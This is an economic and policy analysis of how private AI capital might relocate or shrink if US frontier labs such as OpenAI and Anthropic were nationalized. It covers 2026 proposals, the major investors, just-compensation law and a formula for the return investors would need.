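# Where private AI capital would flow if US frontier labs were nationalized

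## What nationalization could mean and why the destination of capital matters

Nationalization means that a state takes ownership or decisive control of a private company. In 2026, American politicians and commentators began to debate whether the US government should nationalize the country's frontier labs, which develop the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No takeover has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on outside capital, meaning money raised from investors rather than earned from customers or received from a parent company. Much of this money pays for compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run their models. If the government took over the labs, the investors would have to do something else with their money.

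People disagree about how investors would respond to government ownership. NetChoice, an industry group, argues that private capital drives American AI and that even a government seat in the boardroom would halt progress. The Center Square, reporting on a Senate bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies, cited critics who predicted that business would move offshore. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan wrote in June that a government stake might reassure investors by making a company too big to fail, or might frighten them off.

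Opponents of state ownership argue both that private AI investment would dry up and that it would move elsewhere, but the same dollar cannot do both. If the investment dries up, a takeover slows AI everywhere. If it moves, it funds AI development elsewhere, and the world's computing power changes location more than it changes in total. The difference matters most to people who want the state to step in because they think the technology is dangerous. If the capital moves, they would have slowed the labs within the US government's reach and helped to finance others outside it.

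### Four forms of state control

Private capital's response to nationalization depends mainly on whether investors can still buy shares and keep the gains after the state acts. That varies considerably with the form of control. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in the Cairo Review, treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a continuum.

In a full purchase, the government buys all the shares and runs the lab itself. It may pay the old investors well below what they thought their shares were worth, and they get no share of later profits. Because nobody can buy in afterwards, investors who planned to join the lab's next funding round must also put their money elsewhere, whatever price the old shareholders get.

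Under an uncompensated levy, the state takes shares and pays nothing. A fund that owned 10% of a lab before a 50% levy owns 5% after it. The fund can still buy more shares, and each share it holds still carries a claim on profits. Someone who invests only after the levy pays a price that already reflects the state's half, so her expected return need not be lower. But she has to believe that the state will not take more shares or use its votes in ways that reduce profits, which may be hard to believe just after it took half of a company without paying.

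A minority stake leaves private investors free to buy, sell and profit, though they own slightly less of the company if the state paid nothing for its share. The usual example is the chipmaker Intel. In 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to provide it with up to $8.9 billion for a stake of roughly 10%, and Dolan noted that the company's value had quintupled by the following June. This is evidence against the idea that state shareholders always scare off capital, but it covers only one company over ten months, and the rise may have had little to do with the stake. A small holding can also carry large powers. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, for example, lets it veto some corporate decisions. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would guard against this by placing any AI stake in a separate fund and capping or suspending its votes. He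 also uses "nationalization" more loosely than most, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. "Minority stake" is a better term for a passive 5% holding, which gives the state neither ownership of the company nor decisive control.

The government can also direct a lab without owning any of it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made developers report safety tests and large computing clusters under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The Cairo Review expects Washington to go further in stages, first requiring permission for certain training runs and releases, then classifying development and directing how capacity is used. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over military uses of its models showed that such pressure might come from the military. Investors keep their shares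 throughout and can buy more, but they have less assurance that the company will be allowed to sell what it makes. In June 2026, for example, the government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. It lifted the restriction after weeks of discussions and new cybersecurity safeguards, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

### The proposals of 2026

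Senator Bernie Sanders has put forward the most detailed plan. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50% of a company's equity, payable in shares. Companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI would owe the tax 90 days after enactment, and companies that passed the threshold later would owe it within 90 days of doing so. The shares would go to a fund under a seven-member commission, which the president would nominate from a list provided by Congress and the Senate would confirm. Sanders's office expects the commission to vote its shares to block decisions that hurt the public (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Half of the votes is enough to block anything that needs a majority, so this plan is much closer to nationalization than any minority stake.

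The fund could not sell its stock and would pay out 5% of its value each year, at first a little over $1,000 per person. Sanders said that the money would come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms do not make a profit (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Five percent of the fund's $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. If private shareholders received the same dividend per share as the state, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion, which they could not spend on chips. Half of it would go to private investors, who could put it wherever they liked.

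The bill would also block some ways of avoiding it. New companies become liable once they are large enough, so an investor could not avoid it for long by backing a new American lab. Anti-inversion rules would still apply to a company that moved abroad if its management stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same. A lab with foreign founders, managers and owners would seem to fall outside those rules, which would make it more attractive to investors than an American lab that had moved abroad.

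The Trump administration has discussed something much milder. In June the news outlet NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies, including with OpenAI's Sam Altman, mainly about the companies voluntarily ceding shares. The returns would go to public purposes and perhaps to a dividend for households. Trump told reporters the next day that he would look into it. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance indicated the same month that the White House would support government holdings in AI companies. Around the start of October, when TIME asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might". In July, a person familiar with the matter had told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes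 in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Reports of OpenAI's offer rely on anonymous sources. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that the company had proposed giving the government 5% of its equity. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) calculated that value from OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion and described a new public wealth vehicle that would hold the shares without paying cash for them. OpenAI also suggested that other American AI companies give up similar stakes, though it was unclear whether they would agree, according to the Reuters account in The Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5pc stake FT reports*. Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quoted a source who described the conversations as very preliminary, and Altman later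 complained of inaccuracies in the reports. Even if every detail is right, a 5% gift would slightly dilute other shareholders without forcing any investor out.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his coauthor Nathan Sanders argue for full public ownership of the two companies, but only if investors give up on them. Research would go to something like a national laboratory, the data centers would become regulated utilities, and investors would get no golden parachute. A takeover after a crash would displace very little money, because investors would already have lost it or withdrawn it, and they would be unlikely to look for another AI lab. Schneier and Sanders would also limit the resources that go into training, so some of the fall in compute is intended.

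Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for a takeover at the end of October without any such condition, and likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the Cairo Review takes as a sign of contingency planning rather than a policy.

### Which companies the state takes

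If the government nationalized only OpenAI and Anthropic, investors who wanted to own American frontier AI could still buy shares in Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, or in SpaceX, which now contains xAI and listed its stock in the summer of 2026. Little of the money would need to leave the country. But not all of it would buy chips, because an investor who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company.

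To take Google DeepMind or xAI as well, the state would first have to separate the lab from a larger business. The Sanders bill gives companies 90 days to do so. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the separated AI company could not own or lend to non-AI businesses, belong to owners engaged in them, or share officers or directors with them. Alphabet could then no longer own DeepMind and fund it from its other profits, so the lab would need outside capital or public money that it does not need today. Alphabet would keep those profits and might return them to shareholders or spend them on something other than AI.

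The bill also covers far more than the labs, because its definition of an AI business includes data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. A $7 trillion fund implies companies worth about $14 trillion, and OpenAI, at its March valuation, accounts for about 6% of that. Many of the American companies investors might otherwise move their money to would pay the same levy.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

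None of these proposals has become law. On 29 September, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a White House accord that transfers no shares. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on models, and appears to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend what part the federal government should play in regulating AI, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), which puts the task force's report in early or mid-February 2027. When officials met the signatories on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January,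 as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Some labs want more than this. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government have authority to block training or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. That would give the state control without ownership, because investors would keep their shares but the state could stop the work they had paid for.

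The midterm elections changed the odds of a levy, but perhaps not by much. In June Roll Call judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and Trump promised to veto their legislation, as AP reported in *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Schena cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans favored transferring half the companies' stock to a public fund, but a levy still seems unlikely to become law while Trump is president unless he changes his mind.

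Minority stakes face a lower barrier than a full takeover. The federal government now holds equity in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and it acquired these stakes without congressional approval. In early December, Semafor reported that Trump was weighing a stake in Nvidia too, although he had earlier said that legal issues worried him. House and Senate Democrats have already asked for documents on several of the existing deals, and Cato's Tad DeHaven expects the new Congress to investigate them. Minority stakes are therefore the likeliest form of state ownership in the next two years, and they displace the least private money. A full takeover remains hypothetical, and most observers expect one only after some crisis.

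### From money to compute

For a takeover to move AI development abroad instead of shrinking it, several conditions must be met in sequence. Investors must have money available, either because the government paid them for their shares or because they had not yet committed it. They must be willing to invest it in AI again. They also need a destination, which could be a foreign lab, a developer of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) or a company that sells products built on AI. The law must allow the investment. Finally, the recipient must use the money to obtain frontier compute, meaning chips and data centers that can work together to train or run the most capable models.

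More than one of these links is in doubt. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could use emergency economic powers to stop funds, equipment and model weights from leaving. A commenter on its LessWrong copy pointed out that venture investment in 2025 came to about $340 billion in the United States and only $58 billion in Europe. Those figures leave out much of what state-owned investment funds can spend, so the gap overstates the shortage of money abroad. Investors' willingness is harder to measure, but Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, considers their fear of expropriation important enough to build a governance scheme around reducing it through wide international shareholding in private labs.

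The losses at each step multiply. If, for illustration, four fifths of the money survived each of the five steps, about a third of it would end up as frontier compute. The capital would relocate fully only if every step succeeded, and a serious failure at any one of them would be enough for the investment to dissipate. Public spending on the nationalized labs could replace some of what private investors withdrew, so the world's compute might hold steady even if hardly any of the private money reached another lab.

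## Who finances the US labs and what a takeover would leave them to invest

After a takeover, investors could redirect whatever the government paid for their shares and any money they had set aside to buy more shares. Even an investor with a well-known stake may have little to spend if the government underpays or lenders have first claim on the payment.

### The investors

Other companies have supplied most of OpenAI's recent money. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. The month before, Amazon had committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). These seem to be the same round, because $730 billion plus $122 billion is $852 billion. If so, the three companies supplied about 90% of it,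 and the remaining $12 billion came from everyone else, including Abu Dhabi's MGX, which co-led the round.

Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November 2026, when it listed on Nasdaq and sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. A private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors, raised another $26 billion, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for small investors, which would be about $16 billion. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, its existing shares were worth about $1.27 trillion. Employees' options and other rights to future shares bring the total to about $1.75 trillion.

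The listing gave earlier investors a market price for their shares but little cash. Anthropic's plan, published before it set the final price, included 801.3 million new shares and only 23.6 million from existing holders, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, so nearly all of the money went to the company. Amazon sold nothing and must hold its shares for another six months to a year.

The individual holdings below come mostly from press reports, including Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026), Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* and Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026).

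| Investor | Known investment | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic's $30 billion and $65 billion rounds and its listing; OpenAI's $122 billion round; xAI's $20 billion round | 2026 | Varghese |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Anthropic's $65 billion round | May 2026 | Zawya |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | $3 billion in xAI, due to convert into SpaceX shares | February 2026 | Nairametrics |
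| GIC (Singapore) | More than $4.5 billion in Anthropic | 2025–2026 | Asianet Newsable |
| SoftBank (Japan) | $64.6 billion in OpenAI, for about 13% | To October 2026 | Observer |
| ICONIQ Capital (US) | $6 billion in Anthropic | 2025 | Asianet Newsable |
| Coatue Management (US) | $4.75 billion in Anthropic | Since 2025 | Asianet Newsable |
| Sequoia Capital (US) | $3 billion in Anthropic | 2026 | Asianet Newsable |
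| Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks (US) | $2 billion each in Anthropic | May 2026 | Asianet Newsable |
| Amazon | $50 billion committed to OpenAI; about 14.7% of Anthropic | February and November 2026 | Nairametrics; Asianet Newsable |
| Alphabet | About 13.7% of Anthropic; led its $26 billion placement | November 2026 | Asianet Newsable |
| Nvidia | $30 billion committed to OpenAI; joined Anthropic's placement | February and November 2026 | Nairametrics; Asianet Newsable |
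| Public shareholders | $81.3 billion in Anthropic's listing | November 2026 | The National |

The table gives the full size of the rounds that MGX and QIA joined, not the amount each fund invested. Microsoft did not take part in these rounds, but it owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, and later rounds have diluted that stake somewhat.

MGX spreads its money more widely than any other investor here. Abu Dhabi launched it with the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners, and its first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments. Besides the three rival labs, it has backed Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications on their own data, and Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company that grew out of DeepMind. MGX and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it. MGX also has a data center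 venture with the French lab Mistral. According to Varghese, an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Anthropic stake had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the first day's close.

### OpenAI's latest round

OpenAI's most recent fundraising is smaller, and its final terms are still unknown. In October the company was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, having put off its own listing until at least 2027. Several funds from the United Arab Emirates, including MGX, discussed investing a total of up to $10 billion, according to *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (The Business Times, 2026). By 25 October OpenAI had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. Sources cited in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing.

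The first $11 billion arrived by 6 November at the lower valuation. Two investors told Reuters that SoftBank and MGX had taken part, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Bloomberg's slightly different account, relayed by Nairametrics, names Coatue and the asset manager T. Rowe Price in the first payment, places SoftBank in the wider round, and adds that a group of UAE investors has joined. The whole round might reach $20 billion.

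It is unclear how much of that comes from the UAE. Sina's *阿联酋投资者将成OpenAI最大投资方，主权基金入场* (2026), a Chinese commentary, expects the UAE group to be the largest investor and SoftBank to contribute only hundreds of millions of dollars, but it gives little basis for either claim. If the UAE funds kept to the one-third share they discussed in October, they would pay between $5 billion and $7 billion of a $15 billion to $20 billion round. That range is only a guess based on terms OpenAI has since abandoned.

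### How much sovereign money there is

State-owned investors put $66 billion into AI and digitalization in 2025, according to the data firm Global SWF, as reported in The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion*. Mubadala invested $12.9 billion of this, the Kuwait Investment Authority $6 billion and QIA $4 billion. State-owned investors could afford far more, since $66 billion is about 0.1% of the $60 trillion that sovereign funds, public pension funds and central banks hold, according to Global SWF (2026).

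Much of the $66 billion probably had little to do with AI labs. According to Global SWF's summary of the same report, state-owned investors put only $21 billion into AI over six years. Mubadala, Kuwait and Qatar together invested more than that in "digitalization" in a single year, so the category must include much besides AI.

Stanford University's AI Index counted $109 billion of private investment in US AI companies in 2024. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, largely data centers and the equipment inside them. These figures cover different years and different kinds of spending, so they can't be added together or read as shares of one total. The private investment figure covers money that young companies raise, some of it from sovereign funds. The hyperscalers (very large cloud companies) pay for most of their construction out of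 their own profits, and they spend the money on buildings and chips rather than shares.

The same dollar can also be counted more than once. If QIA buys new Anthropic shares, the payment may count as sovereign investment and again as private funding. When Anthropic rents servers from Amazon, the rent helps pay for Amazon's next data center. So the $400 billion is a poor measure of how much investors could move after a takeover. Most of it was never outside capital, though some of it depends on the labs being able to pay their server rent.

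### Why they invested

An investor who only wants a financial return doesn't need to replace one AI lab with another. Hussain Sajwani, the founder of the Dubai property company Damac, said he had made as much from Anthropic in under two years as in thirty years of business. The National's *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (2026) also quotes him on his gains from OpenAI and SpaceX. If those shares became unavailable, he could invest in another fast-growing AI company or build more apartments. Venture firms have less freedom, since they usually promise their own investors to invest in technology companies, but an application company might suit them as well as a lab.

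Amazon, Google and Microsoft want more from Anthropic than a rising share price. They sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A nationalized Anthropic might go on renting Amazon's servers, and Amazon would then keep part of what it invested for. If the government moved the work to its own data centers, Amazon would want another large customer for its servers or a better model of its own. Nvidia similarly wants customers for its chips. These companies are therefore the investors most likely to put their money into computing power again, though perhaps in their own data centers rather than at a rival lab.

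Gulf governments also want an AI industry at home. Humain is an AI company as well as a fund, and G42, one of MGX's founding partners, is also an AI company. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, notes that a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies when Anthropic listed. Investors with this aim might prefer a foreign lab that agreed to build in the Gulf over a more profitable company that did not. They might also decide that good relations with Washington, to which Gulf states and Japan have pledged large investments, were still the best way to get chips and models. If the US government owned a US lab, it would decide who got access.

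It is hard to tell from a portfolio which of these motives matters most. MGX's purchases are consistent with any of them, and its spokesperson told Bloomberg that buying over several rounds had kept its average entry price attractive, which is an ordinary investor's concern. Sovereign funds still invest across many industries but increasingly in a small group of countries with large, trusted markets, according to their international forum (IFSWF, 2026). The United States received 47% of all sovereign investment in 2025 by Global SWF's count, while the amount going to China fell from $10.3 billion to $4.3 billion. On that evidence, a fund that lost its lab shares might buy American power plants before it backed a lab in a country it trusted less, although a seizure without fair payment could change which countries it trusted.

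### SoftBank's debts

The terms of a takeover would affect SoftBank's freedom to reinvest more than any other investor's. SoftBank has concentrated on OpenAI and borrowed much of the money it invested there. Observer reports that its chairman, Masayoshi Son, told a Tokyo audience in November that he had declined to invest in Anthropic because SoftBank was already backing OpenAI. In the three months to the end of September, SoftBank raised a company record of $56.5 billion, including $39.9 billion in bonds and loans. It got most of the rest by borrowing against its other holdings or by taking cash upfront for Intel shares under contracts it will settle later. Some of this replaced older debt, including $30 billion from a short-term loan, so not all of it was new money to spend.

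One of SoftBank's loans, for $10 billion, has terms tied to the value of OpenAI's preferred shares. SoftBank has not pledged the shares, but a large fall in their value can oblige it to put up collateral or repay early, as Observer explains. A takeover at a low price would probably have that effect, depending on the contract. SoftBank also has a $25 billion borrowing facility secured on shares in the chip designer Arm. Those lenders can demand cash or early repayment if Arm's share price falls, which could happen if a takeover frightened investors away from AI stocks. They have no claim on the parent company, so SoftBank could in principle let them keep the Arm shares instead of repaying the loan.

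By its own figures, SoftBank has room to absorb a loss. Its adjusted loan-to-value ratio, roughly net debt divided by the value of its holdings, was 15.9% at the end of September, and its policy is to stay below 25% in normal circumstances. With the debt unchanged, the holdings would have to lose about 36% of their value before the ratio reached 25%. SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $99.6 billion on that date, before the last $10 billion purchase. Whether losing the whole stake would push the ratio above 25% depends on what the other holdings were worth by then, and a fall in Arm's value would raise it further. SoftBank also reported a cash position of about $32 billion, but that includes investments and undrawn loans, which would be less dependable in a crisis.

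Lenders were already nervous about SoftBank's debt even without a takeover. On 6 November the annual cost of insuring that debt against default rose to 4.66% of the amount insured, the highest in four years, according to The Standard's *SoftBank credit risk jumps to 4-year high as AI fears roil market*. Two weeks later SoftBank's shares fell 14.5% in a day. If it lost its OpenAI stake for little or no compensation, it could hardly borrow on a similar scale to back a competitor.

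Full compensation would do the opposite. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 13% of OpenAI is worth about $160 billion, roughly two and a half times what SoftBank paid. SoftBank would recover its original $64.6 billion at a compensation share (the fraction of market value that the state pays) of about 40%. Some of the payment would go to lenders, and some to projects that SoftBank has already started. It has committed billions to data centers that it expects OpenAI to use. *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026) describes this arrangement as a financial loop. If a nationalized OpenAI no longer wanted the space, SoftBank would have to find new tenants before it looked for new investments. But even after repaying tens of billions, it could be one of the largest buyers of AI assets in the world.

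### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Courts usually interpret this as fair market value, which the Supreme Court described in *United States v. Miller* (1943) as what a willing buyer would pay in cash to a willing seller. Courts measure compensation by the owner's loss, so investors could not claim extra for a lab's special value to national defense.

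Anthropic's listing makes this calculation easier because its shares now have a daily market price. OpenAI has only the valuations it negotiates with investors. It sought at least $1.4 trillion in October and accepted $1.25 trillion a few weeks later. New investors in private companies also tend to buy preferred shares, which have rights that ordinary shares lack, so multiplying the latest price by the total number of shares can overstate what the company is worth. Talk of a takeover might also push prices down before the government acted. Courts try to ignore changes in value caused by the taking, but after a month like November 2026 it would be difficult to tell how much of a fall came from fear of nationalization and how much from doubts about AI spending.

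Owners could still end up with much less than the market price. Congress could call the transfer of shares a tax, as Senator Sanders's bill does. Shareholders would no doubt sue, and the outcome is uncertain. The government could also restrict what a lab sells without taking its shares. Courts rarely order compensation for regulation unless it destroys most of a property's value or upsets investors' reasonable expectations.

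The government could also take over the labs by rescuing them. In 2008 it took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan, and a large shareholder, Starr International, sued. In 2015 a judge found that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its powers but awarded Starr nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later ruled that Starr had no right to bring the claim. Courts could apply the same reasoning to lab investors if the government stepped in after a crash, as Schneier and Sanders propose.

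The government would normally pay in money, with interest if it paid late, but it could pay in bonds. When Britain nationalized its railways in the 1940s, it gave their owners government bonds. When Congress reorganized the bankrupt Northeastern railroads in the 1970s, it planned to pay for their lines in securities of the new company, Conrail. The Supreme Court accepted the plan in 1974 because the owners could sue for cash to cover any shortfall. Conrail took over the lines in 1976, but the largest railroad, Penn Central, did not settle on a price until 1980.

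An investor who wants to finance another lab could use Treasury bonds that trade at full value almost as easily as cash. Bonds that she cannot sell for ten years would be little help, as would compensation won after four years in court, because AI investors are used to new funding rounds every few months.

Buying both OpenAI and Anthropic at their November valuations would cost about $3 trillion, counting employees' options. The government would presumably borrow the money. Pension funds, banks and others who bought the new bonds would have less to invest in anything else, including AI. So the payments would give the former shareholders cash without increasing the world's savings by the same amount.

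Foreign owners can claim just compensation too. The Supreme Court held in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) that the Fifth Amendment protects the property of friendly foreigners. Foreign governments' funds have a less certain claim, because some US courts have held that foreign states have no constitutional right to due process.

Investment treaties could also protect foreign investors, but the United States has none in force with the UAE, Qatar, Saudi Arabia or Kuwait. MGX and QIA would have to rely on American courts or on their governments' influence in Washington. GIC is better protected because Singapore's free trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2004, requires compensation for expropriation and lets investors take the United States to international arbitration. Japan's 1953 treaty with the United States also requires just compensation but doesn't provide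 for such arbitration, so the Japanese government would have to bring any international case on SoftBank's behalf. Both agreements contain exceptions for essential security interests, which Washington would almost certainly invoke, since national security is the most likely reason for a takeover.

### An example: $30 billion of shares and $10 billion of plans

Suppose a fund owns $30 billion of a lab's shares at market value and has another $10 billion in cash to buy more. If the government buys the entire lab, the fund can no longer use the cash for that purpose, and what it gets for its existing shares depends on the compensation share.

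| Compensation share | Cash for old shares | Money for planned purchases | Total available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| 50% | $15 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| Zero | $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |

A 50% levy like the one in Senator Sanders's bill would leave the fund with half of its stake and no cash, so the middle row does not describe that case.

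This table should exclude the fund's paper gain, because the fund cannot invest that gain in another lab until someone buys its shares. If it paid $10 billion for shares worth $30 billion before the takeover, its unrealized gain is $20 billion, the same as MGX's at Anthropic. With a compensation share of 50%, it receives $15 billion, including $5 billion of profit. At zero, it loses the $10 billion it paid, but it never had the other $20 billion in cash. A large gain may still have helped the fund borrow or attract clients before the takeover, and it would lose that advantage too.

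The second column of money is reliable only if the fund already has the $10 billion. If it had planned to raise that money by selling a third of its shares, the same value would appear in the table twice. The correct totals would be $30 billion after full compensation, $15 billion after half and zero after none. Debt would also reduce the totals. A fund with $10 billion in the bank that owed $12 billion and had to repay it at once would have $28 billion left after full compensation and $13 billion after half. With no compensation, it would be $2 billion short.

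The lab loses only the $10 billion that the fund was going to invest, since the money for the fund's old shares went to the lab or an earlier shareholder long ago. If the government compensated the fund in full, the fund could invest four times that amount in other AI companies, whereas without compensation it could redirect at most the original $10 billion. Generous compensation would therefore let investors put much more money into foreign labs. A government that wanted to slow AI everywhere would have a reason to pay less, but doing so would frighten everyone else who owns American technology companies.

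Some of the compensation would go to shareholders who aren't looking for another lab to invest in. Anthropic's seven founders own about 1.4% each, and about 5,100 employees each hold stock worth more than $1 million, according to an estimate in The National. A market analyst quoted there says AI workers are already making all-cash bids for homes in New York and Miami. Amazon and Alphabet, which together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, would get a large part of the payment and could spend it on their own data centers.

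The amount that investors had planned to invest is much harder to estimate than the value of what they own. OpenAI and Anthropic raised about $335 billion in 2026, counting their main rounds, the first payment in OpenAI's latest round and Anthropic's listing. Next year's figure could be far lower, since the listing and its private placement account for almost a third of that total and will not happen again. Orders for Anthropic's shares were about six times what was available, according to PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes. Investors often ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction, so the $400 billion in unfilled orders was not necessarily available to another lab.

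Anthropic may not need much more outside money for a while. At the end of June it had $112.4 billion in cash, equal to 80% of all the money it had ever raised, and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The listing and the private placement added $107.3 billion in November. Its computing bill for the first half of the year was about $9 billion, and it made its first operating profit in the second quarter. OpenAI's losses deepened over the same period, so more of the new investment freed by a takeover would probably have been meant for OpenAI than for Anthropic. A government that nationalized Anthropic would get its cash and its models, and could pay for a good deal of computing before it had to replace any private investor.

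## Whether investors would redirect their money or retreat from AI

An investor who still has money after a nationalization will put it into AI again only if another AI company offers a return high enough to offset the risk that a government will nationalize that company too. A short formula gives the minimum return she needs.

### The return that offsets a takeover

Suppose she wants to earn an average of r a year, after allowing for takeovers. Each year there is a chance p that the state takes the company and pays her a fraction c of what her shares are then worth, where c is the compensation share. If the shares grow by g in a year, each dollar becomes 1 + g when nothing happens and c(1 + g) when the state steps in. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is (1 + g)(1 − p(1 − c)). Setting that equal to 1 + r gives the growth she needs before takeover losses:

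g = (1 + r) / (1 − p(1 − c)) − 1

With r at 15%, p at 10% and c at 50%, takeovers cost her 5% a year on average, and she needs a return of 1.15/0.95 − 1, or about 21%. These inputs are illustrations, not estimates. The table keeps r at 15% and varies p and c.

| Yearly chance of takeover | No compensation | Half compensation | Full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.3% | 16.2% | 15% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 17.9% | 15% |
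| 10% | 27.8% | 21.1% | 15% |
| 20% | 43.8% | 27.8% | 15% |

An investor's threshold for reinvesting rises as much with a 10% chance of losing half her money as with a 5% chance of losing all of it. If she trusts the government to pay in full, the chance of a takeover doesn't affect her threshold. Generous compensation therefore encourages reinvestment by leaving investors with more cash and making them less afraid of another takeover.

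If investors require a higher return, a company can still attract them by selling its shares for less. An investor who expects a share to be worth $100 in five years will pay about $50 for it if she needs a return of 15% a year, and about $39 if she needs 21%. At the lower price, the company has to sell about 29% more shares to raise the same amount. So a retreat from AI might consist of smaller funding rounds at lower prices, with few investors leaving altogether.

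Suppose that after the government takes OpenAI and Anthropic, our investor thinks a remaining American lab has a 10% chance of takeover each year and a foreign lab has a 2% chance, with half compensation in both cases. Her thresholds are a 21% return for the American lab and 16% for the foreign one. If she expects to earn 25% from the American lab and 18% from the foreign one, both are worth buying, and the American lab exceeds its threshold by more. If she raises her estimate of the American risk to 20%, that lab's threshold rises to 28% and only the foreign lab is worth buying. If she also expects only 14% from the foreign lab, she leaves AI.

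The formula treats takeovers as random, which probably understates the risk of investing in the labs. Bostrom expects governments to be most tempted to take over AI companies that make enormous profits or become central to national security. He adds that these companies would employ few people for their size and that the public might blame them for job losses. Venture investors rely on a few very large successes to pay for many failures, so they would lose more than the formula implies if the state mainly took the successes.

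Suppose an investment has a 20% chance of returning ten times the stake and otherwise returns nothing, so that it returns twice the stake on average. If the state takes half of the successes and pays half their value, the average falls to 1.5 times. The formula would have given 1.9 times, because the overall chance of a takeover is only 10% and compensation is half.

### Whether the fear would spread

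In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, expects a takeover of one lab to frighten investors in all of them. The essay describes an imaginary escalation in which the government demands access to an Anthropic model, then orders the company to remove the model's refusals. Before the government seizes any chips, senior researchers leave, investors begin to doubt that the lab will keep what it builds, and its valuation falls, making it harder for the lab to raise money and honor computing contracts it signed when fundraising was easy.

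In the hypothetical escalation, the government then guarantees the lab's debts in return for board seats. Work slows, customers leave, and the best models come from domestic rivals, foreign labs or open source. Whichever lab is the target, jhallard predicts a "sector-wide repricing event" once nationalization looks possible.

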